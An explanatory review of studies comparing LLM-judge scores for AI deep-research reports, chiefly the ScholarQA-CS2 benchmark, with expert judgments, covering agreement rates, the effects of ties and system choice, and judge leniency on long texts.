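Experts have to read the reports to show whether a score matches expert opinion, because tests with planted faults don't measure this. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran a test with experts on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from their own employer, the Allen Institute for AI. When an expert compared two reports, the benchmark's result matched the expert's verdict about half the time. Two experts agreed only slightly more often.

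### Four scores and five experts

ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 test questions about computer science that real users typed into a literature research tool. *AstaBench* (2025), which describes the larger set of tests it belongs to, explains the scoring. An LLM judge gives each report four scores, and the total is their average:

- answer recall: the share of needed points that the report covers, with critical points counting double
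- answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that at least partly support their claim
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

For each question, a language model breaks the answers of ten AI systems into points and merges them into a list of needed points. Experts preferred these pooled lists in 70 percent of the comparisons that included them, and preferred lists written by people in 28 percent of theirs. But pooling favors the systems whose answers are used. When the researchers left out one system's answers at a time, the scores of three of five systems fell by 2.5 points on average, and those of the other two fell by less than one.

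The citation scores rely on quotes that the systems supply from their sources. The judge doesn't check that a quote appears in the source, so an invented quote could earn full credit.

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, half of them from a separate development set, two experts each read reports by three of six systems and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. This took each expert 45 to 50 minutes per question. The rankings gave three pairs of reports per question, or 600 in total. The six systems were Elicit, STORM, OpenAI's and Perplexity's deep research systems, and two from the Allen Institute itself.

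The benchmark's scores are rarely identical, so the researchers treated small differences as ties. They set the threshold so that ties were about as common in the benchmark's scores as in the experts' judgments.

### Agreement on systems and on single reports

| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as an expert | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Kendall's tau, single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
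| Kendall's tau, six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the three possible verdicts were equally common, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so 51.6 percent is better than chance. As in the TREC 2024 evaluation, agreement was higher for systems than for single texts.

Six systems are very few for a ranking, though. In the paper's full rankings, the experts and the benchmark order 11 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way. A random order would agree with the experts on at least 11 pairs about one time in seven.

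Most of the mismatch comes from Elicit, which ranked second on the benchmark and fifth with the experts. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the experts may have disliked Elicit's reports partly because the researchers converted all reports to one format. That is possible, but the researchers excluded Elicit only after noticing the mismatch, so the values of 0.70 and 1.00 are too favorable. Someone choosing between Elicit and OpenAI's system would have picked a different one depending on whether they followed the benchmark or the experts.

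### What low expert agreement allows

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0 percent of pairs. This understates their agreement, because a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counts as a disagreement. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9 percent if such cases get half credit. That can't be right, since half credit for all the remaining pairs would raise agreement to only 77.5 percent. The figure would make sense if these cases got full credit, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17 percent of pairs.

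Hwang and colleagues point out that the benchmark agrees with an expert almost as often as another expert does (51.6 percent compared with 55.0 percent). But a score could reach at most 77.5 percent, by matching both experts wherever they agree and one of the two everywhere else (55 + 22.5). On the pairs where the experts agreed, the benchmark gave a different verdict 38 percent of the time. Expert disagreement can't explain those cases, although some of them may be close calls about ties.

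In two studies, automatic methods agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with one another, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also treats agreement between experts, 71.4 percent in its data, as a practical upper bound for such methods. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), the benchmark's evaluator matched the majority of three experts 73.5 percent of the time, while experts agreed with one another 69.8 percent of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which used only ten pairs of reports, an LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58 percent of the time.

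In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs whose relative quality the researchers already knew, and they preferred the better one 66.9 percent of the time. Two people who each do this independently would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 56 percent of cases, close to the 55.3 percent the study measured. A judge that always picked the better output would agree with an annotator 66.9 percent of the time. So 55 percent agreement between annotators doesn't mean that the outputs are equally good.

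Low expert agreement does make it harder to tell good scores from mediocre ones. With the same annotators, a judge that picked the better output 75 percent of the time would agree with them 58 percent of the time. Its agreement with people is only 8 points lower than the perfect judge's, even though it is 25 points less accurate. A study with few reports could easily miss an 8-point gap.

### Why one preference can't test four scores

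Bus reports B and C differ only in their recommendation, so they would probably get the same four scores on ScholarQA-CS2. An expert would prefer report B because report C's recommendation contradicts the report's own figures. All four scores would then count as wrong when compared with the expert's preference, even if each had correctly measured the quality it was meant to measure.

To test each score separately, Hwang and colleagues had experts judge each quality as well as rank the reports, which took about 90 minutes for three reports. The experts marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations of five to eight central claims in each report. Four experts chose questions close to their own field in one round, and five wrote questions about their own research in another. The table shows how often the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts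 when comparing two reports, both on the overall ranking and on the quality being scored.

| Benchmark score | Near field: overall ranking | Near field: same quality | Own research: overall ranking | Own research: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
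| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Answer recall benefits most from the fairer comparison. It looks useless when compared with the experts' overall rankings, but it agrees more than twice as often with the same experts' judgments of coverage. The experts evidently noticed differences in coverage but gave them little weight when they ranked the reports.

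Citation precision hardly changes, and in the first round it does slightly worse on the fairer comparison. One reason is that the experts and the LLM judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with it 75 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69 percent of the time on whether the claim had full support. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient 85 percent of the time, so the benchmark probably makes citations look better than they are.

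People and LLM judges agree more easily on narrower questions. *DRBench* (2025), which tests research for businesses, had people and an LLM judge decide whether each of 264 insights appeared in a list of correct ones. They agreed on 91.3 percent. But this result covers only the matching, not whether a reader would find the report useful.

### Experts who know the question better

Agreement between the benchmark's total score and the experts' rankings fell from 65.0 percent on questions near the experts' field to 57.3 percent on questions about their own research, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a general researcher in the field more than a specialist in the exact topic.

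This is plausible, because a specialist may notice a missing paper that neither the judge nor a colleague from a neighboring field knows about. But the evidence is weak. The percentages are based on 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and the difference could easily be chance. The questions also changed between the rounds, a fifth expert joined, and another system replaced Elicit. Replacing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement, which slightly strengthens the paper's case.

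For individual qualities, the effect of deeper expertise depends on the statistic. Agreement on relevance rose from 43.3 to 54.7 percent with deeper expertise, which the paper calls its strongest effect, but tau fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. The paper reports a minimal effect for answer recall because agreement barely changed, but tau dropped from 0.49 to 0.21.

### Agreement figures from other benchmarks

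Hwang and colleagues list the agreement that similar benchmarks report. One of these is OpenScholar, an earlier benchmark of scientific questions.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | not given | 61.1% |
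| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The figures don't show that ResearchQA has better scores than ScholarQA-CS2. DeepResearchGym's figures aren't percentages, and the benchmarks also treat ties differently. *ResearchQA* (2025) gives partial credit when a judge predicts a tie, while Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

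Du and colleagues compared DeepResearch Bench's RACE scores with the average of three experts' scores. An average is steadier than one expert's score and rarely produces an exact tie, so it is easier to match. This helps explain how RACE can agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another.

The choice of systems may matter most. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their own figures for different subsets of the six systems:

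| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one average, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement ranges from 43 to 84 percent across the rows, even though the experts and the scoring method are the same in each. That range is wider than the range across different benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore show high agreement simply because it includes a weak system. People choosing between commercial systems usually make comparisons like the one in the top row, where the benchmark agrees least with the experts.

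A fair comparison of scoring methods needs the same reports and the same readers. Wu and colleagues came close by applying several methods to the 80 pairs in their human study. GPT-5.5 without any special method agreed with the reviewer on 67 pairs, while the original scoring methods of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks agreed on only 51. The study had a single reviewer, so it can't show whether another expert would have made the same choices.

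### How well LLM judges handle long texts

All these benchmarks depend on LLM judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens, roughly the length of a Gemini report. Their collection, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 test cases with human verdicts. They ran eight judges, two of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. Some runs gave the judge a rubric, a reference text such as an expert's report, or both.

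The table averages the accuracy of the eight judges for each task, meaning how often their verdicts matched the human ones.

| Texts | What people judged | No help | With a rubric | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports as plain text | coverage, insight, following instructions, readability | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports with layout and figures | logical structure, presentation, bias | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
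| Scientific surveys | structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Scientific surveys | content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| Medical reviews | insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Creative writing | creativity, style, emotional effect | 57.7% | 57.8% | – |
| Long solutions to problems | whether the final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |

A reference helps judges a great deal when it contains the right answer, but most research reports have no such reference. A rubric helps with plain research reports, presumably because it lists the qualities the experts scored. But for the surveys, a rubric made the judges better at assessing structure and worse at assessing content. They did little better than chance at assessing insight in medical reviews, and extra guidance did not improve their results.

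The paper compares these results with a random baseline of 50 percent, which is too high for some of the tasks. When a judge scores research reports one at a time and gives two the same score, that pair counts as wrong unless the human scores are also equal. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was right on only 35 percent of pairs of reports with layout and figures. Its scores still had a positive rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores, so it was not ordering the reports backwards. Runs also count as wrong when the input was too long for the model or the model refused to score it.

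When the researchers swapped the order of the two medical reviews in each pair, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first verdict on 56 percent of pairs, and even the most consistent judge did so on 21 percent. Accuracy fell with longer texts on three of the six collections but not on the others, so length alone doesn't explain the judges' errors.

One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software in detail, but it had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another report described the wrong streaming technology, yet Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

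### Faulty scores or different readers

The two cases and *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) support the view that when the scores disagree with experts, the scores are wrong. In the *LitReview Arena* study, 105 annotators who had written AI papers compared literature reviews on topics they knew. These experts agreed with one another 86.1 percent of the time on which review was more useful overall, while an LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed with them 60.6 percent of the time. The experts ranked reviews written by people first, but the judge ranked them eighth of ten. Two LLM judges agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, so they seem to share preferences that the experts don't have.

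Some of this gap comes from the set-up. Experts preferred the human review to the machine's in 77 percent of comparisons with a clear winner, so many pairs were easy for them. The judge also got only half credit when the experts saw no winner. Newer judges did better with the same simple prompt. The rank correlation between the judge's ranking of systems and the experts' was 0.47 for the original judge and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 0.98 when the prompt included examples of experts' verdicts. A better model and a few examples can largely remove the disagreement, so it reflects a weakness in the judge rather than a difference of opinion.

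The opposing view is that experts disagree because they need different things from a report. A city's finance officer might rank the bus reports by their cost figures and its depot manager by their information on charging, and neither would be wrong. Hwang and colleagues found such differences when they compared each expert's rankings of reports with their judgments of single qualities. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. No single score matched all five experts well, and the researchers conclude that one evaluation can't suit every reader.

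How much experts agree with each other also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, where taste presumably plays a larger part.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can't fully put their standards into words. They tried to make a small language model imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. This fits their argument, but the model may have been too weak to apply the criteria, and the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals.

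Some disagreements, however, do not reflect considered preferences. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that experts who compared the content of long surveys were partly influenced by titles and headings. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed only 55.6 percent of the time on which review supported its claims better, even though this is less a matter of taste than overall usefulness is. Checking citations takes time, and some experts may have done it more carefully than others.

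The most direct evidence on the two views comes from a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues. They showed experts 151 cases in which the LLM judge had disagreed with them about a passage's relevance, along with any reasons the judge had given. The experts insisted on their own verdict only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Otherwise they accepted the judge's verdict or called the difference subjective. Experts on questions near their field accepted the judge's verdict more often, while those who had written the question more often called the difference subjective.

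The experts themselves considered few of these disagreements to be clear errors by the judge. But they had just read its arguments and nobody had argued the other side, so some may have been persuaded too easily. The follow-up was also limited to relevance and to the reports with the largest disagreements. The paper doesn't report a test in which the same experts ranked the same reports again after a few weeks, which would help to separate stable preferences from careless reading.
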